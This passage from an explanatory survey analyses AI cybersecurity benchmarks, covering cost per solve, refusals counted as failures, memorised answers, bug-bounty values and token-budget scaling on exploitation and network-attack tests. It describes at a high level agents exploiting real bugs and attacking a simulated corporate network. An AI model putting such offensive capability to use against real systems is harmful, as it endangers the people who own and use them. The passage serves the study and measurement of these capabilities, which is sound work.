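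Kassianik and colleagues also reran the defensive questions on DeepSeek v4 Flash with the cap doubled to $4.20. The agent earned 73.9% of the points, compared with 73.0% under the lower cap, and the interval for the difference runs from −4.9 to +6.9. The researchers call this their cleanest direct check on the budget, but the agent spent less in total with the higher cap, $39.29 compared with $43.50, and averaged only 42 cents per run.

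The defensive runs also had a limit of 250 messages, which DeepSeek v4 Flash reached in 8 of its 93 runs under the lower dollar cap and in 14 under the higher cap of $4.20. Under the higher cap, it answered correctly in 76 runs and failed in 17. If the runs that reached the message limit were failures, as seems likely, that limit ended most of the failed runs before the model could spend the extra money, so doubling the dollar cap tested very little. Kassianik and colleagues mention that the message limit may also have lowered the scores of models that make many calls.

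Their explanation for the pattern is still plausible. On a hacking challenge, more money pays for more commands and for another attempt after a false start. On BOTS v1, it often pays for more searches after the agent has overlooked the log field that holds the answer, and an agent that doesn't notice its mistake can keep searching for a long time.

### What a correct answer cost

The costs per point in *Beyond Success Rate* seem to be about three times too high, at least on the defensive side. For GPT-5.5, the study reports a total cost of $56.42 and a cost of $6.76 per 1,000 points, based on a score of 8,345 points. But that score is the average for one pass through the questions, and the total cost appears to cover all three passes.

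The caps make it possible to check this. One pass has 31 runs costing at most $2.10 each, so it could cost at most $65.10, apart from small overshoots. DeepSeek v4 Pro cost $71.82, which is $6.72 more.

The figures for DeepSeek v4 Flash provide a stricter check. Every run that scored a point in its first set cost less than 80 cents, and the model answered 83% of the questions correctly. Even if every successful run had cost 80 cents and every failure $2.10, a single pass would have cost about $32, but the reported total is $43.50. Both checks assume that the original cap included the look-up fees, as the replay did. In either case, 93 runs could easily account for the total spending.

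| Model and cap | Total spending | Published cost per 1,000 points | Recalculated over three passes | Cost per correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | $56.42 | $6.76 | $2.25 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, $2.10 | $71.82 | $8.96 | $2.99 | $0.91 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 | $43.50 | $5.79 | $1.93 | $0.56 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $4.20 | $39.29 | $5.16 | $1.72 | $0.52 |

The correction lowers every figure by the same factor, so it does not change the order of the models, but it matters when comparing these costs with those in another study or with an analyst's wages. On this test, GPT-5.5 cost almost twice as much in total as Opus 4.8 and earned fewer points.

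The replay also puts an upper limit on GPT-5.5's cost per solve on Cybench. GPT-5.5 solved 107 of its 117 runs for at most 80 cents each, and the other ten runs could have cost up to $2.10 each. The total is therefore at most about $107 for 110 solves, or 97 cents per solve. A figure well above a dollar would suggest that it was inflated by the same factor of three.

### Refusals counted as failures

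Some models did badly on Cybench because their providers' safeguards blocked the work. Kassianik and colleagues count a refused run as a failure, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved the other 11, scored 9.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model from the same family, refused 39 runs and solved 77 of the remaining 78. Content filters stopped all 117 of Claude Fable 5's runs.

Kassianik and colleagues then had their account verified through OpenAI's programme for trusted users and ran the GPT-5.6 models again about two weeks later. On Cybench, Sol rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra from 65.8% to 85.5%, while Luna, the smallest of the three, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. On BOTS v1, where refusals were rare, all three lost between 12 and 14 points. Verification is the obvious explanation for the gains, but it should not make a model worse at searching logs, so something else probably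 differed between the two rounds, possibly the software behind OpenAI's service. Kassianik and colleagues therefore do not attribute the changes to verification alone.

Counting refusals as failures makes sense for somebody choosing a model to use, since a refusal leaves the work undone, but it makes Sol's 9.4% badly misleading as a measure of how dangerous the model could be. Excluding refused runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because safeguards may block some kinds of challenge more than others, and the 11 runs that got through may have been unusually easy. It is clearest to report refusals and the status of the account alongside the solve rate, because the same model on the same tasks can otherwise appear near both the top and the bottom of a table.

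Refusals also affect the comparison between attack and defence. Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the defensive points, with refusals in only 5 of 93 runs. Its zero on Cybench cannot be used to compare its hacking ability with its skill at searching logs, and a larger budget would not have raised that score.

### Answers without the logs

Splunk published BOTS v1 years ago, and models may have seen the questions and answers in training. To check for this, Kassianik and colleagues asked the questions without giving the agents tools to search the logs or the web. In one version the models saw only the question, and in the other they also received the earlier questions and answers, as in the normal runs.

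| Model | Question only | With earlier questions and answers | Normal run with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Three models earned about half the points from the question alone. Memory of the dataset is a more likely reason than guessing, which doesn't explain why Sol does so much better than Luna on the same questions. Still, a few answers may be easy to guess, and the earlier answers reveal some of the later ones. As Kassianik and colleagues note, the test cannot show how a model came to know an answer. Terra and Fable 5 score close to Opus 4.8 with tools but far lower without them, so a high score is possible without much help from memory or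 guessing.

Contamination matters even more for the claim about spending. A remembered answer costs almost nothing, so a model that knows many answers will score early and gain little from a higher cap. Opus 4.8 earned 74.8% of the points without opening a log, and with tools it had 91.3% by the 80-cent mark. Its budget curve is flat partly because it could earn most of its points without investigating. Fable 5 and Terra would be better suited to a budget test, but the replay covers only the four older models in the table of gains. Cybench is also public, so memory may have made some of its challenges cheaper to solve, and scores on both tests are weaker evidence of performance on new incidents and targets than they seem.

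Kassianik and colleagues recommend running such checks alongside every public SOC benchmark. They also plan to extend the study to two later Boss of the SOC datasets, with 51 and 58 questions, the second largely about attacks on cloud services. Both datasets are also public, so adding them would help more with the small number of questions than with contamination.

### Spending in other defensive tests

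DeepSeek v4 Flash gained nothing on BOTS v1, but it did clearly better on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's test of writing detection rules, when Garg and colleagues raised its message cap. On CTI-REALM, an agent must complete several stages before it can submit a rule, so stopping early greatly lowers its score. On BOTS v1, the agent has to find one fact per question, and the harness supplies the earlier facts.

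Investigating logs is far harder when the agent isn't given a question to answer. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the times of the malicious events, with no hints. The logs came from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times shifted and the names disguised to make remembered answers much less useful. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, correctly flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. It is older than Opus 4.8, which scored 93.9% on BOTS v1, but a gap that large must come mostly from the difference between the tasks.

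Because the models miss most of the events, this benchmark would be a good place to test a larger budget, but the published costs compare different models. *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the security conference Black Hat MEA, reports that Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events at $17.98 per run, GPT-5 found 2.24% at $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% at $0.19. The first figure is slightly higher than the one from Chona and colleagues, perhaps because it was averaged differently. Opus 4.6 therefore cost about 17 times as much as GPT-5 and found twice as many events. Spending more may improve results in defence, but Opus 4.6 could equally be a better model that happens to be expensive. The benchmark also comes from Simbian, which sells AI agents for security teams and benefits if general-purpose models do badly.

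Comparisons between models are just as hard to interpret on other tasks. On finding and patching bugs, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol at 77.98% for $1.34 per test and Gemini 4 Argon at almost the same score for $5.11. Measuring how much extra spending improves a score requires running the same model at several budgets.

Reading the evidence can also cost far more than it does on BOTS v1, where Splunk searches the records and returns only the matches. *HIDBench* (2026) has models look for intrusions in records of activity on individual computers. On one of its datasets, Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $2.94 per file and Gemini 2.5 Flash about one cent. A $2.10 cap would not have let Opus 4.6 finish a typical file. A larger budget would help an expensive model on such work, up to the amount it needs to read the evidence.

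*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tests investigations that begin with little more than an alert. Their software simulates a company, including employees who log in from unfamiliar countries while travelling or download many files for innocent reasons, and adds one of 74 attacks. The agent learns, for instance, that one employee received a suspicious email, and has to work out what else happened. Agents using GPT-5.5 and at most 20 model calls named 82% to 88% of the attackers' addresses, domains and similar traces, but only 61% to 72% of the traces they named belonged to the attack.

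Amouyal and colleagues tested one agent design with three times as many innocent events that look suspicious, and separately with three times as many events in total. Its precision (the share of the traces it named that belonged to the attack) fell only slightly, from 69% to 67% in the first test and 65% in the second. An agent with 20 calls therefore seems to do about as well on a large set of logs as on a small one, presumably because a database query can search either.

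Amouyal and colleagues also tried a design called Reflexion, in which a second model criticises the first draft of the report and the agent then investigates the gaps. This did not solve the problem of false leads. The result fits the idea that more work of the same kind adds little, though they did not vary the cap. More calls might well help with the slow attacks in their set. In an invoice fraud spread over several weeks, agents usually noticed the first suspicious event but missed what followed, and reported only 38% to 75% of the expected findings.

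BOTS v1 hardly tests whether an agent mistakes harmless activity for an attack, because every question concerns an attack that happened. Dealing with false alarms is a large part of real defensive work. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's incident-response agent on 794 cases and found that it recognised 97.1% of real incidents but dismissed only 73.4% of false alarms. Spending more to check an alert before reporting it could be worthwhile even if it uncovered no further evidence, but BOTS v1 scores would not show the benefit.

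Extra computation can also help with defence when the model has already been given the evidence. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) presents reports of what a malicious program did when run in an isolated environment, followed by multiple-choice questions. On 478 of these questions, *CT0* reports that a small model got 20.7% exactly right when it answered briefly and 25.7% when it could reason first, which took a second model call. Cutting each report down to half its fields did not help. The gain is about 24 questions, and answering a question about one report is much simpler than conducting an investigation.

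A larger budget doesn't always help with attack tasks, either. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests whether agents can find flaws in the rules of real applications, such as one that lets a user access somebody else's data. Its main test allows 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. In a smaller experiment with looser limits, agents succeeded eight times, but five of those successes would have fitted within the original limits, and seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. On the automation software n8n, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18 over 238 turns, tried 10,000 possible identifiers one after another and probed several other parts of the system. It ran out of time without proposing a flaw, because it had not worked out which user, object and application state the attack required.

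## Finding and patching bugs in real software: BountyBench and CyberGym-E2E

The agent that spent $13.18 on the n8n task never worked out what the attack required. An agent's chance of success and its costs both depend on how much it knows about the bug at the start, and BountyBench tests agents at several levels of this knowledge. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 bugs that had earned someone a reward. Many companies and open-source projects pay such rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report security bugs, and sometimes also to whoever fixes them. The bounties in BountyBench range from $10 to $30,485.

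### Three tasks for each bug

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. It did not check who owned a project before deleting it, so one user could delete another's work. Agents face three separate tasks for this bug, as they do for every bug in the set.

In the detect task, the agent gets the source code, the running system and any logins it needs, but no description of the bug. It must write a script that attacks the system. The grader runs the script against the vulnerable version and then against versions in which the known bugs have been repaired one at a time. If the attack stops working once a particular bug is repaired, it must have relied on that bug. The grader also accepts an attack that visibly damages the system, for example by taking the server down, because otherwise an agent would get no credit for finding a real bug that hasn't been recorded.

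In the exploit task, the agent gets the full bug report and a script that checks for a specific result, such as the deletion of a certain Lunary project. The agent's attack must produce that result on the vulnerable version and fail on the patched one.

In the patch task, the agent gets a description of the bug and has to change the code to fix it. For Lunary, adding one condition to one line is enough. The grader rebuilds the system, runs tests to check that it still works, and then runs a ready-made attack, which should now fail. A custom agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped the attack in 34 of the 40 tasks, but in ten of those its patch broke something else.

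Zhang and colleagues gave each agent up to three attempts per task and stopped at the first success. The custom agents had 50 turns per attempt, while the two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, had no limit on turns or tokens.

| Agent (2025) | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Detect: bounties / cost | Patch: bounties / cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $3,720 / $123 | $14,152 / $45 |
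| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $2,400 / $70 | $14,422 / $21 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $1,350 / $185 | $13,862 / $82 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $1,025 / $203 | $11,285 / $66 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | $0 / $44 | $4,420 / $29 |

These models are now several generations old. The commercial agents were far better at patching (87.5% to 90%) than at exploiting (32.5% to 57.5%), but much of that gap seems to come from the harness, which makes it weaker evidence of an advantage for defenders. o3 patched 90% of the bugs when run in Codex, which has a special tool for editing files, but only 35% when run in the custom agent, which had a plain command line and a turn limit. Refusals probably also lowered Codex's exploit scores, since Codex with o3 refused 14.1% of the time.

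OpenAI's later *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in tests on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Agents did best at exploiting the contracts, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, and worse at detecting and patching bugs. When searching for bugs, they sometimes stopped after finding one. So neither result shows whether agents are better at attack or defence in general.

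### Bounties earned and money spent

Zhang and colleagues calculate the dollar value of an agent's work by adding up the bounties for the bugs it detected or patched and subtracting its running costs. Codex with o3 detected five bugs worth $3,720 and cost about $123 to run, a net gain of almost $3,600. The costs are totals for all 40 tasks, although the paper's main table labels them as costs per task.

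The costs of the commercial agents are also rough estimates. Zhang and colleagues had only a total bill for each agent, so they divided it among the tasks in the proportions they had measured for the custom agents. Claude Code's estimated cost was more than twice as high for detecting as for patching, but the actual difference may have been smaller.

The gain leaves out most of the money and time a bounty hunter would spend. All 40 tasks use software already known to contain a bug worth paying for, but a hunter also spends money searching software where there is nothing to find. Setting up a task took Zhang and colleagues up to tens of hours, and settling a report with a real organisation can take months. A patch also has to do more than pass an automatic test. Under Huntr's *Terms of Service*, the platform pays for a fix only after the project's maintainer or Huntr's staff confirm it.

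Zhang and colleagues report that the eight agents together detected bugs worth $9,700 and patched bugs worth $69,508. These totals count each bug once for every agent that solved it. A real bug bounty programme would pay for each bug only once, which reduces the totals to $5,825 for detection and about $14,794 for patching.

A few large bounties also dominate the totals. The largest reward for a fix is $7,621, equal to more than half of the $14,422 that Codex with o4-mini earned for 36 patches. The custom agent with GPT-4.1 earned $4,420 for 20 patches, so it can't have fixed the bug with the largest reward. The same agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched only four more bugs but earned two and a half times as much.

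### Harm or work?

The programmes' rules suggest that bounties mostly reflect the harm a bug could do, and none of the three programmes cited here bases rewards on the hours spent finding it. curl's *BUG BOUNTY* grades reports with a standard severity score, and Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* offer rewards for "impactful and practical" bugs. GitHub's *How is the bounty reward determined?* lists how hard the bug is to exploit, how much it exposes and what share of users it affects. The difficulty of exploiting a bug is the attacker's work, not the finder's, and it presumably lowers the reward because a difficult attack is less likely.

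Rewards also depend on how a bounty program is funded. The Internet Bug Bounty pays for bugs in curl and some other widely used projects from a pool that partner companies fund. It gives 80% of each award to the finder and 20% to the project for the repair, however hard the repair is. Across BountyBench, rewards for fixes average about a quarter of those for reports, so the patching totals are a very poor measure of how much work patching takes.

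If bounties rose with the work involved, bugs with larger bounties should also cost agents more to exploit. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, allows a small check of this. The two security companies built ten websites with weaknesses modelled on real cases and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. Eight of the real cases had a known bounty.

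| Bounty in the original case | Agent's cost per success |
| --- | --- |
| $2,000 | under $1 |
| $3,000 | under $1 |
| $4,800 | under $1 |
| $5,000 | $1 to $10 |
| $12,000 | not solved |
| $18,000 | under $1 |
| $20,000 | $1 to $10 |
| $27,500 | $1 to $10 |

A bug's bounty is at best loosely related to what it costs an agent to exploit. A bug with an $18,000 bounty cost less than a dollar to exploit, while the $5,000 one, an upload folder left open to the public, cost more because agents often failed to guess the folder's name. An experienced human tester would find it quickly, so the work a bug takes an agent can also differ from the work it takes a person.

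A bounty is therefore best read as one programme's estimate of possible harm, limited by what it can afford, rather than an estimate of the victims' losses. Zhang and colleagues give the exploit task no dollar value because the harm from an attack is harder to quantify. OpenAI's benchmark comes closer to measuring harm, since its agents succeed at exploitation by draining funds from contracts on a test blockchain, but that only works for software that holds money. Bounty prices also go out of date, and Huntr has since moved from ordinary bug bounties to competitions on breaking AI systems.

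### Hints as a second setting

BountyBench gives the agent one of four levels of information about the bug: nothing, its general type (from CWE, a public catalogue of weaknesses), the type and the title of the bug report, or the entire report. The first level is the detect task and the last is the exploit task. Success rose with each level.

Costs also fell as the agents got more information. The five custom agents, whose costs Zhang and colleagues measured exactly, spent a total of $796 with no information, $711 with the bug's type, $657 with the type and title, and $295 with the full report. They succeeded in 4 of 200 tasks without information, at about $199 per success, and in 95 with the full report, at about $3.11 per success. Part of the saving comes from stopping after the first success, but a good description of the bug helped these agents far more than a moderately larger budget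 would have.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent without a hint could try each possible bug type in turn, spending more to make up for the missing information. Whether this is profitable depends on the agent. When given the correct type, the eight agents found bugs worth an average of $58 per task and spent $3.28. Trying all 27 types in the benchmark would therefore cost about $88, more than the expected bounty. For Codex with o3, the same calculation gives about $66 in costs and $166 in bounties. These estimates assume that an attempt with the wrong type costs as much as one with the right type and earns no bounty.

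Wiz Research and Irregular varied the size of the search area instead. When each agent had a single website to attack, the models solved nine of the ten challenges. Six of these cost less than $1 per success and three cost $1 to $10, including failed runs. When agents were given the whole domain that hosted all the challenges, they no longer solved all nine, and the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, to between $1 and $10. The agents switched between sites and tested surface problems without following up promising leads.

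A narrow search area helps only if the bug is inside it. In a real investigation, Wiz and Irregular gave an agent three directories that an earlier scan of a web server had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, almost all on variations of the same idea, and found nothing. A human investigator scanned for more directories, found an administration page with a default password, and got in within about five minutes. A larger budget would probably not have helped the agent, because it kept looking in the wrong place.

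### From a codebase to a tested patch: CyberGym-E2E

In BountyBench, detecting and patching are separate tasks, and an agent that fails to find a bug still gets a description of it for the patching task. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) requires one agent to do both in a single run. It is also much larger, with 920 bugs from 139 projects.

CyberGym-E2E's bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing, or feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs. The programs run with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and print a report when it misuses memory. This makes grading simple, but it limits the benchmark to memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, and excludes bugs that would not cause a crash, such as Lunary's missing ownership check.

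The agent gets the source code and a working build environment, and must produce an input that crashes the program and a patch that prevents the crash. The grader checks the result in four stages:

1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
2. The same input no longer crashes the patched program.
3. The project's own tests still pass.
4. The patch also stops the crash caused by the original input from OSS-Fuzz.

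A run succeeds if it passes the first three checks. The fourth only shows whether the agent found the recorded bug or a different one. While working, the agent can run every check except the fourth on its own files, so it can tell whether it has finished.

The agent has to search for bugs in projects with a median of about 613,000 lines of code, and the median official fix changes seven lines. In a separate patch-only setting, the agent receives the crashing input and the crash report, and only has to write the fix.

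Preparing the tests took the most care. Shi and colleagues had AI agents write scripts to build and test each project, and experts then rejected 26% of the candidate tasks they reviewed. This process produced the 615 tasks used in the budget experiments, and the set later grew to 920. The main results use a limit of 90 minutes and $10 per task.

| Model | Tasks | Patch only | Stage 1: crash found | Stage 3: success | Stage 4: recorded bug |
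| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no dollar cap | 920 | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

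Finding a bug is much harder than fixing one, and it accounts for most of the cost. Removing the dollar cap raised Opus 4.6's score by less than two percentage points in the patch-only setting but by almost 25 on the full task. The newer models rarely fail to patch a bug once they have triggered a crash. GPT-5.4 wrote an acceptable patch for 97% of the bugs it triggered, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

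Most successful runs fixed a bug other than the recorded one. Shi and colleagues count these as successes, which seems right for a defender, who benefits from any real repair. But the choice affects the ranking, since GPT-5.4 is ahead of the uncapped Opus 4.6 on the main measure but behind it on the recorded bugs.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a good repair either. A small share of the patches added a check at the point of the crash but left the underlying error in place. Vals AI's CyberBench uses a somewhat stricter test than CyberGym-E2E, comparing the patched program with the maintainers' version on inputs the agent has not seen.

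### Thirty to 90 minutes, $1 to $10

Shi and colleagues also varied the time and cost limits separately. The table gives the share of the 615 tasks that passed the first three stages.

| Limit per task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 13.9% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| 60 minutes | 23.2% | 20.8% | 15.3% | 10.6% |
| 90 minutes | 34.1% | 22.6% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
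| $1 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 17.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 22.6% | 20.7% | 10.6% |

In the tests of time limits, Opus 4.5 had no dollar cap, while the other models seem to have kept their $10 cap, since their scores at 90 minutes match their scores at $10. Shi and colleagues conclude that extra time brings diminishing returns. That holds for the other three models, but Opus 4.5 gained more from the third half hour (10.9 percentage points) than from the second (9.3).

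The instructions warn the agent that compiling takes time and tell it to allow up to 20 minutes for a check. On a slow project, a 30-minute limit may therefore leave time for only one or two checks.

Raising the dollar cap from $5 to $10 increased Opus 4.5's success rate from 11.0% to 19.2%. More than half of its runs reached the $10 cap, so the average task used between $2.50 and $5 of the extra money, and each additional success cost roughly $30 to $60. That could be a low price for finding a serious bug in widely used software, but it is far more than the few dollars per success in the web challenges. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from the same increase, probably because it had stopped making progress before its budget ran out.

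### Why an expensive model looks weak

Opus 4.5 ranks last under the $1 cap and first in the 90-minute row. Its tokens cost much more than the other models', so a dollar cap stops it early, as with the expensive model in the Cybench example. Its low score at $1 is therefore a very poor measure of its ability to find bugs.

Only Opus 4.5 ran without a dollar cap, so the results don't establish that it is the best of the four models when money doesn't matter, though Shi and colleagues suggest it is. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were both still improving between $5 and $10, and might have improved further with a higher limit.

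The newer models show how much the cap can hide. Under the $10 cap, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 28 percentage points. With the cap removed for Opus 4.6 alone, the lead shrinks to 3.3. Most of the difference was due to price, but a buyer with $10 per task should still choose GPT-5.4. (Even $10 is small beside the token allowances in some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests.)

The harness can waste money in the same way. Under the same limits, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. OpenHands tended to load entire files into the conversation, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines.

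Price has since become an even weaker guide to performance. In November 2026, Vals AI ranked a model called Wonder first on CyberBench, with a score of 80.36% at $3.66 per test. GPT-6 Luna scored 76.25% at $0.13 per test, and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% at $0.05. These scores can't be compared with those on CyberGym-E2E, because CyberBench averages results for crash-finding and patching and uses newer bugs. A cap of $1 per test on CyberBench would probably lower Wonder's score substantially but have little effect on the other two.

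### A second attempt with feedback

Shi and colleagues also let the two Claude models retry the tasks they had failed. Each retry began in a new conversation, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why its result had failed the checks. The success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2% for Opus 4.5 without a dollar cap, and from 10.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet 4.5.

The second attempt succeeded on about 11% of the tasks Opus 4.5 had failed and 5% of those Sonnet 4.5 had failed. For Sonnet 4.5, this was a much better use of money than a longer first run, since doubling its cap from $5 to $10 had added only 0.2 percentage points. The case for a second attempt is weaker for Opus 4.5, because the last 30 minutes of its first run had added more than the whole second run did.

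Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to the feedback and say that without it, agents that fail a task once nearly always fail it again. But they do not report a success rate for a second run without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from trying again.

### Did the models remember the bugs?

All the bugs in both benchmarks were public before the tests, so the models' training data may have included information about them. To check this, Shi and colleagues compared each model's success on bugs disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

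| Model and cap | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no dollar cap | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, $10 | 21.7% | 13.0% |

Opus 4.5's rates on older and newer bugs are almost the same. GPT-5.2 did noticeably worse on the newer bugs. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16 to 0.19), but that is weak reassurance because the percentages and p-values would fit a group of only about 46 newer bugs, too few to rule out a fairly large effect. GPT-5.2 could also have done worse because the newer bugs are harder.

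For BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for the official identifiers of known vulnerabilities. They found identifiers in 192 runs in which the agent had to find a bug without the full report, and the correct one in 49 of these. Only three of those 49 runs succeeded, all on a curl bug whose identifier was in the title the agent received. Agents detected $9,700 worth of bugs without hints, of which $7,920 came from bugs published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

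Memory therefore seems to matter less here than on Boss of the SOC, where a remembered fact is a complete answer and some models earned half the points without opening a log. An agent that remembers a bug in CyberGym-E2E still has to construct an input that crashes the program and write a patch that passes the tests, although knowing where to look could save it much of the search.

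## Scores as the token allowance grows: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The $10 cap on CyberGym-E2E stopped some models while they were still solving more tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets much higher limits of up to 50 million tokens for a single hacking challenge and 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from these tests and five benchmarks from other fields to study how scores rise with inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task.

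### Two tests with very large allowances

The first test is a set of 71 CTF challenges in areas such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI keeps them private, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. McFadyen and colleagues had results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The second test is a cyber range called The Last Ones, with results for five models. The agent starts with access to a company's network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing login details and moving between machines. The score is the share of steps completed. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the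 attack.

The token limits count everything the model reads and writes, including the conversation so far, which it rereads at each turn. A conversation this long would also outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness therefore replaces older turns with a summary that the model writes. In the study's main experiment, it did so whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, and the security tests used a similar method. A single turn just below that threshold uses about 130,000 tokens, so 50 million tokens would allow fewer than 400 such turns. Turns soon after a summary use far fewer tokens, so a real run can be considerably longer. A summary may also omit a detail that the agent needs later.

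The harness reported whether the agent had completed the task, but gave no hints about partial progress. An agent with a wrong answer could therefore keep working until it succeeded or ran out of tokens.

Each model had five runs per task, or 355 runs for the full set of 71 challenges. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that a run with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, the full set would cost about $3,550 per model.

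### The curve and its slope at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues draw a budget curve for each model, with *S(t)* as its average score within *t* tokens. To see whether a model was still improving when the tokens ran out, they compare its score at the cap with its score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{S(\text{cap})-S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Dividing by the denominator, about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. For example, a model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 61.5% at 50 million has a slope of 1.5/0.301, or about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase.

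McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when the slope is below 1. All ten models were above that threshold on the CTF challenges, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

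This finding shows that most of the curves had not gone completely flat, but it doesn't show that a larger allowance would have added much, because the threshold for counting a model as still improving is very low. A slope of 1 corresponds to a gain of 0.3 percentage points from the last doubling. One run out of 355 is worth 0.28 points, so two late successes are enough to pass the threshold. On the range, where five runs have 160 steps in total, one more step in one run is enough.

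The size of the gains below the cap is better evidence. AISI reported in March that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the allowance rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in a set of 71. It also found that each doubling of the allowance added roughly the same number of percentage points. Scores therefore keep rising, but each further gain takes more tokens. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds about as much as going from 1 to 2 million.

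Newer models also gained more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ranked the models by release date and by how steeply their scores rose once they began to succeed. On the CTF challenges, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.944, where 1 means identical order.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older ones could not, because it needs fewer tokens, or because it succeeds more often on tasks that older models solved only occasionally. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five runs succeed, so one lucky success is not enough. They measure efficiency and reliability only on tasks within reach.

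For each measure, they fitted a regression on the model's release date, the task's difficulty and the interaction of the two. They scaled the dates so that the span from the oldest model to the newest equals 1. The date coefficient therefore estimates the change over the whole year for a task of average difficulty.

| Measure on the CTF challenges | Coefficient | Estimated change from oldest to newest model |
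| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach: chance that a task is within reach | +0.488 | up 49 percentage points |
| Efficiency: log₁₀ of output tokens per success | −0.599 | about 75% fewer tokens |
| Reliability: share of runs that succeed | +0.218 | up 22 percentage points |

McFadyen and colleagues attribute progress across all the benchmarks mainly to reach and reliability, because efficiency improved unevenly. Efficiency improved most on the security challenges. Part of that gain could come from comparing different sets of tasks, but the newest models still used about 60% fewer output tokens on the 27 challenges that every model could solve. Their token allowance could not necessarily be cut by 60%, because the cap also counts the text a model reads.

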